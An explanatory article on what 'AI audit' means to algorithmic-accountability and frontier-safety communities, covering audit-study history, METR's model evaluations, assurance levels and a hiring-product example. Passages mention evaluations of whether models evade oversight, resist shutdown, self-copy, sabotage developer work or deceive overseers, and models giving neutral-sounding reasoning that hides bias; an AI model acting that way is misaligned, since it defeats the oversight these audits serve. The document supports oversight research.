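# What "AI audit" means to algorithmic-accountability and frontier-safety communities

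## Two practices that came to share one word

An AI audit, in the loosest sense, is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that makes it, by people who did not build the system. In early December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised the White House that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promise is voluntary, and the published commitments do not define the auditor's qualifications or what the audit will cover.

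Two communities have long called for independent AI audits, but they came to the word "audit" separately and usually mean different things by it. The algorithmic-accountability community consists of researchers, journalists, civil-rights groups and auditors who study discrimination and other harms from AI systems in use. For them, an audit usually means finding out how such a system affects people. The frontier-safety community consists of researchers, evaluators and policy groups who study severe risks from frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They usually mean testing such a model for dangerous abilities or for goals its developer did not intend, often before release, and they increasingly want to inspect the developer too.

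### From housing testers to algorithm audits

The older practice began in American civil-rights work. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces it to the 1940s and 1950s, when civic organisations and researchers worked together to document race relations. No statute yet protected civil rights, so campaigners had to rely on persuasion, and they needed figures on how often discrimination happened. Residents gathered many of these figures themselves through "community self-surveys", with training and support from researchers.

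In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies of this kind in the housing market, and the method took the form social scientists now call an audit study. Two testers who differ in race but are alike in every other respect the researchers can control approach the same landlord, and the researchers record how the landlord treats each. A single pair of visits proves little, but a discriminatory trend can appear over many pairs, as Kun (2025) explains in *Can AI be Accountable?*

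Live testers always differ in more than one respect, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it. Many researchers therefore turned to correspondence studies, in which they send employers fictitious applications that match in education and experience but carry different names, such as "Emily" and "Lakisha". Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements this way, sending four résumés to each employer, and found that employers called back applicants with Black-sounding names markedly less often. The method let a few researchers run studies on a scale that had once required teams of testers, but it showed them less of the hiring process. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of over 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in employment, which found only 13 that followed applicants as far as a job offer, although substantial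 further discrimination occurs after the callback. The communities that had helped design the early studies also mostly stopped taking part.

Software then began to make some of the decisions that landlords and employers had made. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when someone searched for a Black-sounding name than for a white-sounding one. Penn HCI's course slides, *AI Auditing*, treat this result as an early milestone. A year later, *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed using audit studies to examine internet platforms in general. The paper opens with SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, whose display rules staff had tuned to favour the airline's own flights. US regulators responded in 1984 by making the ranking criteria available to anyone who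 asked.

Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure alone would do for a modern search engine. Nobody can read discrimination off a large body of code written by a team of engineers, they argued, and some harms may arise only when the code meets a particular set of data. It is better to feed the system inputs and study what comes out. They set out five designs:

- a code audit, in which researchers obtain and read the algorithm;
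- a noninvasive user audit, in which ordinary users report or share what the platform showed them;
- a scraping audit, in which a script sends the platform repeated queries;
- a sock-puppet audit, in which programs pose as users with chosen characteristics;
- a crowdsourced audit, in which paid or volunteer testers do what the sock puppets would have done.

They preferred the crowdsourced design partly because scripts and false accounts risked violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking statute, whereas a person paid to run a web search probably did not.

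The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across a market, and no individual landlord mattered much to the result. An algorithm audit of a platform targets a named company, sometimes one with nearly the whole market. Sandvig and colleagues concluded that such audits must be "inherently oppositional", closer to investigative reporting than to a survey, and that the companies would fight back. They noted that the audit study is distinct from financial auditing and that several of their five designs are not experiments, but they thought the word "audit" was useful enough to justify using it loosely.

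By 2021, Vecchione and colleagues observed, others had stretched the term further, to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including plain accuracy tests, attempts at reverse engineering and checks on the political balance of a news feed. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 that met their criteria, on systems in areas such as hiring, health care, criminal justice and social services. They found the practice was also well established outside universities, among journalists, civil-society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies.

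Some of the best-known cases involve face recognition. One outside audit found high error rates for darker-skinned women. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran members of the US Congress through Amazon's face-recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had ignored its advice to set a 99% confidence threshold for public-safety uses. The ACLU answered that it had used the product's default of 80%. Vecchione and colleagues use the case to argue for auditing systems under actual conditions of use. The evidence they cite supports this, because it shows that some police departments have departed from recommended use by searching with composite sketches and photographs of celebrity lookalikes.

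Some people in the accountability tradition want audits to happen before a system causes harm. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them then at Google, pointed out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that outside audits tend to come after a system has already hurt people, and that outsiders generally see only its outputs. They proposed an internal audit, carried out by a dedicated team of employees during development. The team would check the product against the company's declared principles, and its findings could inform a decision to abandon the product if the risks outweighed the benefits. The tradition therefore can't be defined by when its audits take place, even though most of its famous cases concern products already on sale.

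### From red-teaming to frontier audits

The frontier-safety practice has a much shorter history, and it began with concern about what a model could do rather than evidence of what a product had done. Around the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, a team led by Beth Barnes at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could gain resources on their own and evade human oversight. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) dates the public account to 17 March. In an interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes explained that AI systems will potentially become very dangerous, and that someone should check whether they are safe before anyone builds them, and certainly before anyone connects them to the internet.

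Nobody involved had a settled name for this. OpenAI described it as part of its "expert red teaming", which means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find out how it fails or how people could abuse it. Others called it an audit. The team, which had by then left ARC to become an independent non-profit named METR, objected in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, asking people not to consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. The tests had been informal pilots. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally expected the results to affect the decision to release. It also lacked the access a proper evaluation needs, because OpenAI had not let it fine-tune GPT-4 (train the model further for a particular task) or given it the final version. METR's reasons are a fair list of what outsiders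 were assuming when they called the work an audit.

In May 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and policy institutes proposed a more systematic programme in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023). They defined extreme harm as damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption to the social and political order. They divided the testing into two kinds. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model is able to contribute to such harm, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws or giving usable instructions for building a weapon. Alignment evaluations test whether the model is inclined to cause harm, for instance by pursuing goals nobody gave it or resisting shutdown. As a rule of thumb, they advised developers to treat a model as highly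 dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to run these tests before, during and after training. They expected the developer's own staff, outside researchers with access to the model, and external auditors to carry them out. They reserved "external model audit" for an independent evaluation meant to inform a judgement about whether the model is safe to deploy, or whether a new one is safe to train. They conceded that the supply of such auditors was under-developed.

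METR is now one of several specialist evaluators, along with Apollo Research, which is best known for testing whether models deceive their overseers. Governments have also set up their own bodies, in particular the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these two institutes found safety problems in pre-release tests that developers then fixed before launch. This is some evidence that outside testing can change a product, but the companies took part voluntarily, and at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators still had no more access than an ordinary customer.

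*Frontier AI Auditing* appeared on 15 January 2026, alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, had worked at OpenAI for seven years as a policy researcher and adviser. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought, and that it meant to promote audits and develop standards for them without becoming an audit firm, though Brundage mentioned plans for a few pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*. AVERI is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators that has issued a first standard, AEF-1, which Brundage rates as an early "bronze".

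Brundage and colleagues describe an audit that goes well beyond the tests of 2023. Auditors would have deep access to confidential information, which they would use to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier auditing in this sense "does not yet exist". Among the closest examples they found was METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. They count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. METR had refused to call its work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit. In this review, it examined a company's argument about risk as well as a model's behaviour, which is closer to what accountants do.

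### Borrowings between the communities

The frontier-safety writers drew on the earlier work. Shevlane and colleagues cite Raji's papers on internal and external auditing, and present their proposal as an extension of a toolbox that already included measures of gender and racial bias. Brundage and colleagues list internal algorithmic auditing frameworks and surveys of the algorithmic-audit field among the work they build on. On the accountability side, the survey by Birhane and colleagues covers audits of large language models, some of them patterned on security audits.

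Some people belong to both communities. A. Feder Cooper, who works at AVERI and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, also co-wrote two papers on how to measure the capabilities and risks of AI validly, one of which deals with comparing red-teaming results. Cooper wrote both with Solon Barocas, one of the three historians of the civil-rights audit quoted above, and others. The labels are useful for describing habits of emphasis, but sorting the field into two camps would misplace a fair number of its members.

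### The basic vocabulary

A **model** is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A **system** is the model plus everything around it in use, such as its instructions, filters, settings and connections to other software. Amazon and the ACLU were arguing about a system, because the threshold was a setting that could be moved to change the matches without changing the model.

The **developer** trains the model or substantially extends what it can do. The **deployer** uses a system for some purpose, such as a bank screening loan applications. One company can be both, but a hospital or police force that buys its software is usually only a deployer.

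**Evaluation** is the broadest of the terms for testing. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. An audit normally contains evaluations, but a developer can routinely evaluate its model without anyone auditing it. An **impact assessment** covers who stands to gain or suffer from a system and how. The organisation that plans to build or use the system often writes it beforehand, and auditors may later check whether its predictions came true.

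The terms for who does the auditing cause the most confusion. In a **first-party audit**, an organisation examines itself, as in the scheme of Raji and colleagues. In a **second-party audit**, the auditor is a contractor or business partner, and in a **third-party audit**, an outsider. Writers disagree about where a paid outsider belongs. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor "internal" if it has a contract with the target, even if it is an independent firm that the law requires the company to hire, and "external" only if it has no contract. Brundage and colleagues call an auditor "third-party" if it is genuinely independent, and accept that the company will often pay for the audit. An audit firm that OpenAI engages by 31 December would therefore be an internal auditor to Birhane and colleagues, but could be a third-party auditor to Brundage and colleagues.

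## What makes an assessment an audit

Accountants have the most detailed written description of what an auditor does, and many people who want AI audits measure their own practice against it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the profession's international standards, uses "audit" only for the examination of financial accounts. A professional who examines something else, such as a sustainability report or a company's compliance with a law, carries out an "assurance engagement" under a separate standard, the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). By that strict definition, an examination of an AI model is not an audit, but it may still share the features that let outsiders rely on an assurance engagement, and those features are specific enough to check.

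### The accountants' five elements

ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, says every assurance engagement must have three separate parties, a subject that someone can properly examine, suitable criteria, enough good evidence and a written report.

Of the three parties, the responsible party answers for the thing being examined, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users rely on the result. In the IAASB's definition, the practitioner "aims to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence in order to express a conclusion", and the conclusion must raise the confidence of people other than the responsible party. Consulting does not qualify, since a consultant generally works for the client's benefit alone. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) still uses the same wording.

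Criteria are the benchmarks an assessor judges against. They must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the intended users must be able to see them. The standard uses customer satisfaction to illustrate why this matters. One assessor might count complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases within three months, and they could reach different results about the same company without either making a mistake.

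The practitioner then needs enough evidence of sufficient quality to support a conclusion. Without it, the practitioner must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. A practitioner who can see in advance that the client's restrictions would make a conclusion impossible should normally refuse the job.

A practitioner can reach a conclusion in two ways. In an attestation engagement, someone else (often the company itself) has already measured the subject against the criteria, and the practitioner checks the result. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring.

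Practitioners also offer two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states that the company's report follows the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only that nothing has come to light to suggest that the report is materially wrong. The practitioner must also warn readers that this assurance is substantially lower. Neither level is normally expressed as a percentage, and even reasonable assurance is not certainty, partly because practitioners test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

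### Three definitions from AI research

For Birhane and colleagues, an audit is an independent assessment that compares "an identified audit target" with "articulated expectations". Its aim, stated or unstated, must be accountability. Each part of this has a particular meaning:

- "Independent" means operationally separate from the engineers who built the system, so a separate team inside the same company can qualify.
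- The target must be a specific system, although a widely used open-source model may stand in for a product that outsiders cannot reach. Auditors of the exam-monitoring company Proctorio, for instance, tested OpenCV, the open-source software underneath its product.
- The expectations can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the "four-fifths rule", a test used in American employment cases that flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's.
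- The accountability aim means that the findings should feed into some consequential judgement about the technology. On this ground Birhane and colleagues excluded many academic papers that study fairness or safety in the abstract.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes AI audits as "structured evaluations designed to identify risks and improve transparency" that assess how well models and methods meet specific criteria. Researchers from institutions including MIT and Apollo Research presented the paper at FAccT, a leading algorithmic-accountability conference.

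For Brundage and colleagues, third-party auditors use deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verification here means confirming that a particular statement is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used.

All the definitions require a standard, but they differ in how firm it must be. Before starting, an accountant needs criteria that pass five tests. Birhane and colleagues require only that someone has stated an expectation, and "specific desiderata" could mean almost anything an assessor can write down. Brundage and colleagues let the developer's own promises form part of the standard, which makes the audit easier to define but rewards a company for promising little. To guard against this, they also include applicable regulations and industry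 best practice in the standard.

Brundage and colleagues, like the accountants, want the auditor to be an outsider, while Birhane and colleagues accept a separate team of employees. Casper and colleagues' definition does not mention the auditor, though their argument concerns external audits.

The definitions differ most over evidence and outcome. Only the accountants' definition requires a formal conclusion, and only the accountants and Brundage and colleagues include a requirement about evidence. Casper and colleagues treat access as varying between audits and determining how far to trust them. For Birhane and colleagues, an audit must help to hold someone to account, so a thin study based on public outputs can qualify, while a thorough study without that purpose does not.

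### Four levels of confidence in a frontier audit

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), adapting the idea from accounting that assurance can be stronger or weaker. At higher levels, the auditor has more access and time, and can rule out more kinds of error and deceit.

**AAL-1, limited assurance**, covers one system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors query several versions of the model through an interface, where they can read its written reasoning and switch some safeguards on and off. They also see a limited set of internal documents and interview key staff. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They take the company's statements largely at face value, and would miss abilities that appear only with sophisticated prompting. A typical conclusion would be that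 three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

**AAL-2, moderate assurance**, takes months. The auditors get partial access to the model's internals, unredacted safety arguments, records of decisions, and interviews with staff across several departments. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose negligence or cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

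**AAL-3, high assurance**, is a multi-year engagement paid for by someone other than the audited company. It gives auditors full access to every model, authority to examine any decision, and an account of the company's computing power detailed enough to reveal a major undisclosed training run. The auditors should catch most concealment, though not extremely sophisticated deception.

**AAL-4, very high assurance**, is for cases where the audited party may be trying hard to cheat, such as an arms-control-style agreement between the United States and China. It requires several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks built into the hardware.

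Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two higher levels several million dollars a year, though all these estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the end of 2025, AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of 2026, given enough investment, and were unsure about the two higher levels.

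They also concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit by some standards in other fields. AAL-1 shares the name "limited assurance" with the accountants' weaker form of assurance, and uses similar negative phrasing ("we found no evidence that ..."). But the IAASB standard requires a practitioner giving limited assurance to look for intentional misstatements as well as honest ones, and to weigh a company's statements against other evidence. An AAL-1 auditor often has little other evidence.

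### Scope and independence

The AALs form a single scale, on which access and scrutiny generally increase together. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group in Washington, places any assessment on two axes that a single scale tends to merge.

The first axis is scope, described here from broadest to narrowest. An exploratory assessment looks for harms without a fixed list, such as through open-ended red-teaming or interviews with people whom a system might affect. A structured assessment works through a set taxonomy of harms. A focused one investigates a single harm, or checks a procedural requirement, using whatever methods suit. A specific one applies a defined metric or benchmark, such as a ratio of selection rates. Narrower assessments produce results that are easier to compare and act on, while broader ones are more likely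 to find problems nobody anticipated. However, critics can more easily dismiss broad assessments as unrigorous, and the assessor has more room to avoid awkward topics.

The second axis is independence, which Bogen divides into low, moderate and high. It depends on how far the organisation under examination controls which systems the assessor sees, what questions the assessor may ask and what becomes public, and on whether the assessor hopes for more work from it. Two reviews of hiring software were similar in scope but differed in independence. The audit firm ORCAA reviewed a product for its maker, HireVue, which then required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report. The academics who reviewed a rival product by pymetrics published their contract and protocol, received payment before delivering results, and kept the right to publish their findings.

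Bogen discusses METR's evaluations with developers under low independence, even though METR is an outside organisation, and cites METR's warning that people should not mistake them for meaningful oversight. She rates the independence of the US government's pre-release testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as moderate because the parties did not disclose the details. Highly independent assessors, such as journalists, academics and campaigners, can usually examine only what a company has released, by which time people may already have been harmed.

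### Is a dangerous-capability evaluation an audit?

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 is a good case to check because METR tested the model before release and published a long account when it came out in August 2025. METR considered whether the model might cause a catastrophe by greatly accelerating AI research, copying itself and evading shutdown, or sabotaging its developer's work. It estimated from mostly software tasks that GPT-5 could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person around 2 hours and 17 minutes. OpenAI also let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about the model's training. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk in any of the three ways.

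The three parties were OpenAI, which was responsible for the model, METR, which examined it, and the public, which could read the result. However, METR did not have full control over what it published, because OpenAI's legal and communications staff had the right to review and approve the text before publication.

The criteria are the weakest element. METR named the dangers it was looking for and used a measure it had already applied to earlier models, not one designed around GPT-5. But no outside standard set the length of task a model could complete before it became too dangerous to release, so METR had to make that judgement itself. Bogen recommends that evaluators define the range of acceptable results before they test, as an accountant would require.

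METR's own tests supported a bounded claim about what the model could do. Its wider conclusion also depended on OpenAI's answers about training, which METR largely had to take on trust. Under the accountants' rules, this evidence could support limited assurance at best. METR did publish a clear written conclusion, which many evaluators do not or cannot do. Brundage and colleagues found that public reporting of outside evaluations was sparse and that the contracts behind them were usually confidential. The GPT-5 evaluation is therefore a favourable example of current practice.

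METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report resembled an attestation engagement because METR was judging an assessment that Anthropic had already made. With GPT-5, METR had to do most of the measuring itself.

An assessment's name doesn't always show which of the accountants' elements it has. The audit required by New York City's bias-audit law has the clearest legal claim to the name, but it lacks the element accountants care about most, a conclusion. An independent auditor calculates a hiring tool's impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. The law prescribes this calculation but sets no passing score. Accountants would call this an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, which they do not count as assurance because the practitioner carries out steps that others have specified and reports the facts without drawing a conclusion.

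*Gender Shades*, the best-known study of facial analysis done without the companies' invitation, compared the error rates of commercial products across combinations of gender and skin tone. The researchers chose the criterion themselves and could see only the products' outputs. Still, they named the companies, published a clear conclusion and, by their own later account, prompted three major providers to reduce the disparities substantially.

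A company's internal auditors can have unusually good evidence because they can read the documents and question the engineers. ICAEW's *The five elements* allows management and the board to be two of the three parties, even though they belong to one organisation, but the practitioner is still a separate party. Under the IAASB standard, an internal audit is material that an outside practitioner may use after checking its quality.

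An academic benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to many models. It has the most explicit scoring of all, but it usually has no responsible party and no conclusion beyond a score.

| Assessment | Three parties | Criteria set beforehand | Evidence | Conclusion, and for whom | Whose definition it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5 | Yes, but OpenAI approved the text | In part: named dangers, no agreed limit | Direct tests, plus OpenAI's answers on trust | Yes, for the public | Birhane; Casper; Brundage at the lowest level, arguably |
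| New York bias audit | Yes | Fixed formula, no passing score | Selection or scoring data | Ratios only, for the public | Birhane; Casper |
| *Gender Shades* | Yes, but the companies had not agreed to take part | Chosen by the researchers | Outputs only | Yes, for the public | Birhane; Casper |
| Internal audit | No outside practitioner | Often the company's own principles | Potentially extensive | Yes, usually for managers or the board | Birhane, if the team is separate; Casper |
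| Academic benchmark | Usually no | Fixed scoring, rarely a passing score | Test results | A score, for researchers | Casper, loosely |

None of the five fully meets the accountants' definition, but four meet Birhane and colleagues'. This suggests that the two definitions serve different purposes. Readers can use the accountants' definition to judge when to rely on a conclusion, and Birhane and colleagues' to identify work that could hold a company to account.

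### Evidence for an audit, or the audit itself

One response is that capability evaluations are evidence and were never meant to be audits. The audit is the judgement that someone draws from that evidence. The accountants' standard already allows a practitioner who lacks specialist knowledge to use an outside expert's work. The practitioner must check the expert's competence and objectivity, agree the scope of the work and decide whether the result is adequate, and remains fully responsible for the conclusion. The IAASB evidently expects such arrangements to matter, since its amendments on using external experts (IAASB, 2026) will apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

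On this view, a laboratory that tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon is the expert, and somebody else should decide what its findings mean for the safety of the company's products. This fits METR's reasons for saying that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. It also helps keep readers from being misled by a sound test of one model when the company runs a riskier model internally. But often no outsider interprets the findings, so the developer decides both what they mean and whether to release the model.

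The opposite objection is that the accounting model would exclude the work that has revealed the most. *Gender Shades* and the news organisation ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, both went ahead without a company's agreement. An uninvited audit is possible under the IAASB standard, because someone other than the examined company may commission the work. But the practitioner would normally have to ask the company to confirm in writing that it had supplied all the relevant information. A company that opposed the study would probably not sign, and the practitioner might then have to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one, even if the findings were striking.

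Requiring suitable criteria raises a similar problem, because exploratory work looks for harms that no one has yet defined and so cannot begin with a complete standard. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes predefined standards in its general description of an audit, but it also quotes the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". If Power is right, criteria come partly from earlier audits, and a field that counts only work with settled criteria as auditing will be slow to develop them.

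This objection is persuasive for studies that aim to discover problems, but weaker when people rely on an audit's conclusion. Neither definition guarantees results. Birhane and colleagues, who use the broad one, found that only a subset of AI audit studies lead to the accountability they seek. Professional auditing, which the strict definition takes as its model, has also failed: Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, which had professional auditors and still collapsed in accounting scandals. But a hospital that buys a system because someone has "audited" it needs to know who stands behind the conclusion and what standard they applied. A certificate must therefore provide this information, although a pioneering study can do without it.

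The accountants' standard also allows a practitioner to give assurance on only one aspect of a subject if suitable criteria exist for that aspect alone. The practitioner may need to make clear that the conclusion does not extend to the rest. An auditor could therefore conclude that a developer had run the safety tests it promised before releasing a model, even if there is no agreement yet on what level of capability makes a model too dangerous to release.

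## What is audited: a system in use, a model or a company

An auditor can examine a deployed system, the model inside it, or the organisation that developed the model. This choice largely determines which harms the auditor can find. Algorithmic-accountability researchers usually start with a system in use, because people lose jobs and loans because of particular systems in particular institutions. Frontier-safety researchers started with the model, since anyone who obtains it can use its abilities, and have since moved towards auditing the developer.

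### The three-layer scheme

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) set out the first systematic plan for covering all three. Earlier auditors had mostly checked an application against the requirements of its sector, such as recruitment or medical diagnosis. A large language model has no single purpose to judge it by, and because one company trains it and many others adapt it, an auditor can't observe all its effects. The paper therefore proposed governance audits of the developer, model audits before release, and application audits of products built on the model.

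| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access needed | Who should undergo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Procedures, incentives, who answers for failures, and a dated record of the model's development | Documents, staff, premises and training data | Every developer |
| Model | Performance, response to unexpected inputs, leakage of training data, truthfulness | The model's parameters and training data | Every developer, for its models |
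| Application | Whether the product's purpose is lawful and suits the model, and how the product affects people over time | Inputs, outputs and public documents | Selected products |

The three audits are meant to inform one another. Application auditors use the model auditor's report on the model's weaknesses to decide what to look for, and records of a product's effects go back to the developer. A governance auditor then checks that the developer has a way of using those records. Mökander and colleagues assign discrimination mainly to application audits, because what counts as unjust varies with context and jurisdiction. A model auditor can find causes of discrimination, such as skewed training data, but can say little about whether anyone will suffer it.

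*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) extended the scheme to generative AI. Writers on frontier safety kept the governance and model layers but changed the third. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) divides audits of advanced AI into governance, security and model audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) has a "system" level, but it covers the developer's own access controls, monitoring and incident response. Neither of these two schemes has a separate layer for the product that an employer or a hospital buys.

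### One hiring product, four audits

Suppose a software company sells a product that reads résumés and ranks applicants. The product runs on a frontier model from another company. An employer buys the product, adds a description of the job and the workplace, and has its recruiters review the ranking.

An auditor of the model might submit the same résumé under different names and compare the answers. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that leading models showed little bias in simple tests like this when the instructions warned against it. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The bias consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones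 and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications, so reading it would not have revealed the bias. A model auditor could therefore accurately report a clean result and still miss bias in the product. The same auditor might well find that the model can help with cyberattacks, which people in the hiring business are unlikely to test for.

An auditor of the product would use its real instructions and settings, which could reveal the bias that the simple test missed. But Karvonen and Marks found that different combinations of details changed the bias unpredictably, so a result for one employer's settings may not hold for another's.

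The product auditor also has to decide which harms to measure. Xu, Li and Jiang's *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models prefer résumés they wrote to résumés written by people, even when the quality is the same. The measured bias ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. An auditor who compares outcomes only by race and sex could miss this bias.

Products that summarise applicants instead of ranking them raise another difficulty. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million AI-written résumé summaries in which only the applicant's name varied. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language shifted subtly, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this produced instability in both directions instead of a consistent disadvantage for one group, and a conventional fairness audit might not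 detect that instability.

An auditor examining how an employer uses the system would study what recruiters do with its output. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such review protects applicants by having 528 people screen résumés alongside simulated AI systems with racial preferences. Wilson reported that people accepted the bias unless it was obvious. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that in an experiment of this kind, people chose the AI's favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, but chose equally across groups without its help.

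In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters working alone produced candidate lists that were fairer between men and women than the AI's recommendations. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates by hand.

The two studies aren't directly comparable. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, and its AI is a matching program, not a frontier model. The recruiters also chose when to consult it, often based on how difficult the job seemed. In the American experiment, participants saw the names, and the researchers had built the bias in. Still, the contrast suggests that an auditor can't tell whether a shortlist is fair from the fairness of the ranking alone, and must also know how recruiters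 work. Even an audit of use has limits, since Jobindex doesn't learn whom its clients hire.

An auditor of the model's developer would ask who approved the release, how well the company protects the model from theft, and which unreleased models its staff already use. The hiring product would probably never come up. Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only deploy or integrate other companies' models, which excludes the employer and probably the software company too. They want auditors to cover intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on AI. A biased ranking might count as unintended behaviour if the harm were large enough, but Brundage and colleagues don't name discrimination in any of the four categories. They do say that assessments of particular sectors and deployments are needed as well as frontier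 audits.

### Why a pass does not carry over

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company or product by one part of it. Two of their four examples apply directly to the hiring product. Safe components can make an unsafe whole, much as models that looked fair in a simple test became biased in a realistic one. An audit may also be out of date if the developer has since replaced the model or the software company has relaxed a filter. The other two examples concern the developer. An auditor may examine the safest of a company's models and miss a riskier one, or may inspect a well-defended customer interface while the stored model behind it has weaker protection.

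A good result for the system doesn't show that the model is safe either. Even if the employer's impact ratios show no disparity year after year, the model might still be able to find and exploit software flaws for another customer, because ranking résumés doesn't test that ability. That ability doesn't necessarily make the hiring product dangerous if its users can only submit résumés.

However, some defects in a model do carry over to the products that use it. Mökander and colleagues advise model auditors to concentrate on characteristics that affect products in predictable ways. Karvonen and Marks reduced hiring bias by editing a model's internal representations of race and gender, which kept the bias below 2.5% in every setting they tested. A defect in a model is therefore a good reason to inspect the products that use it, and the best repair may be in the model itself. Products still need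 testing even if an audit finds no defects in the model.

### From the model to the company

If a model plainly can't help anyone build a weapon, outsiders can worry less about the developer's safeguards. This was one reason to concentrate on testing models. Gomez and colleagues argue that this reasoning weakens once models cross higher capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Safety then depends more on filters, monitoring, security and the people who run them, and an auditor can't judge those by testing the model's abilities.

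Developers also use models internally before releasing them. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company's internal tools may have broader permissions than its public product. During this internal deployment, staff could misuse a model, someone could steal it, or the model could take harmful actions, so an audit that waits until launch would be too late. Gomez and colleagues found that these risks were still largely outside external assurance at the end of 2025, and Verma and colleagues quote Charlotte Stix and colleagues, who judged governance of internal deployment to be "absent". The account of computing power that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have could also reveal unannounced internal deployments.

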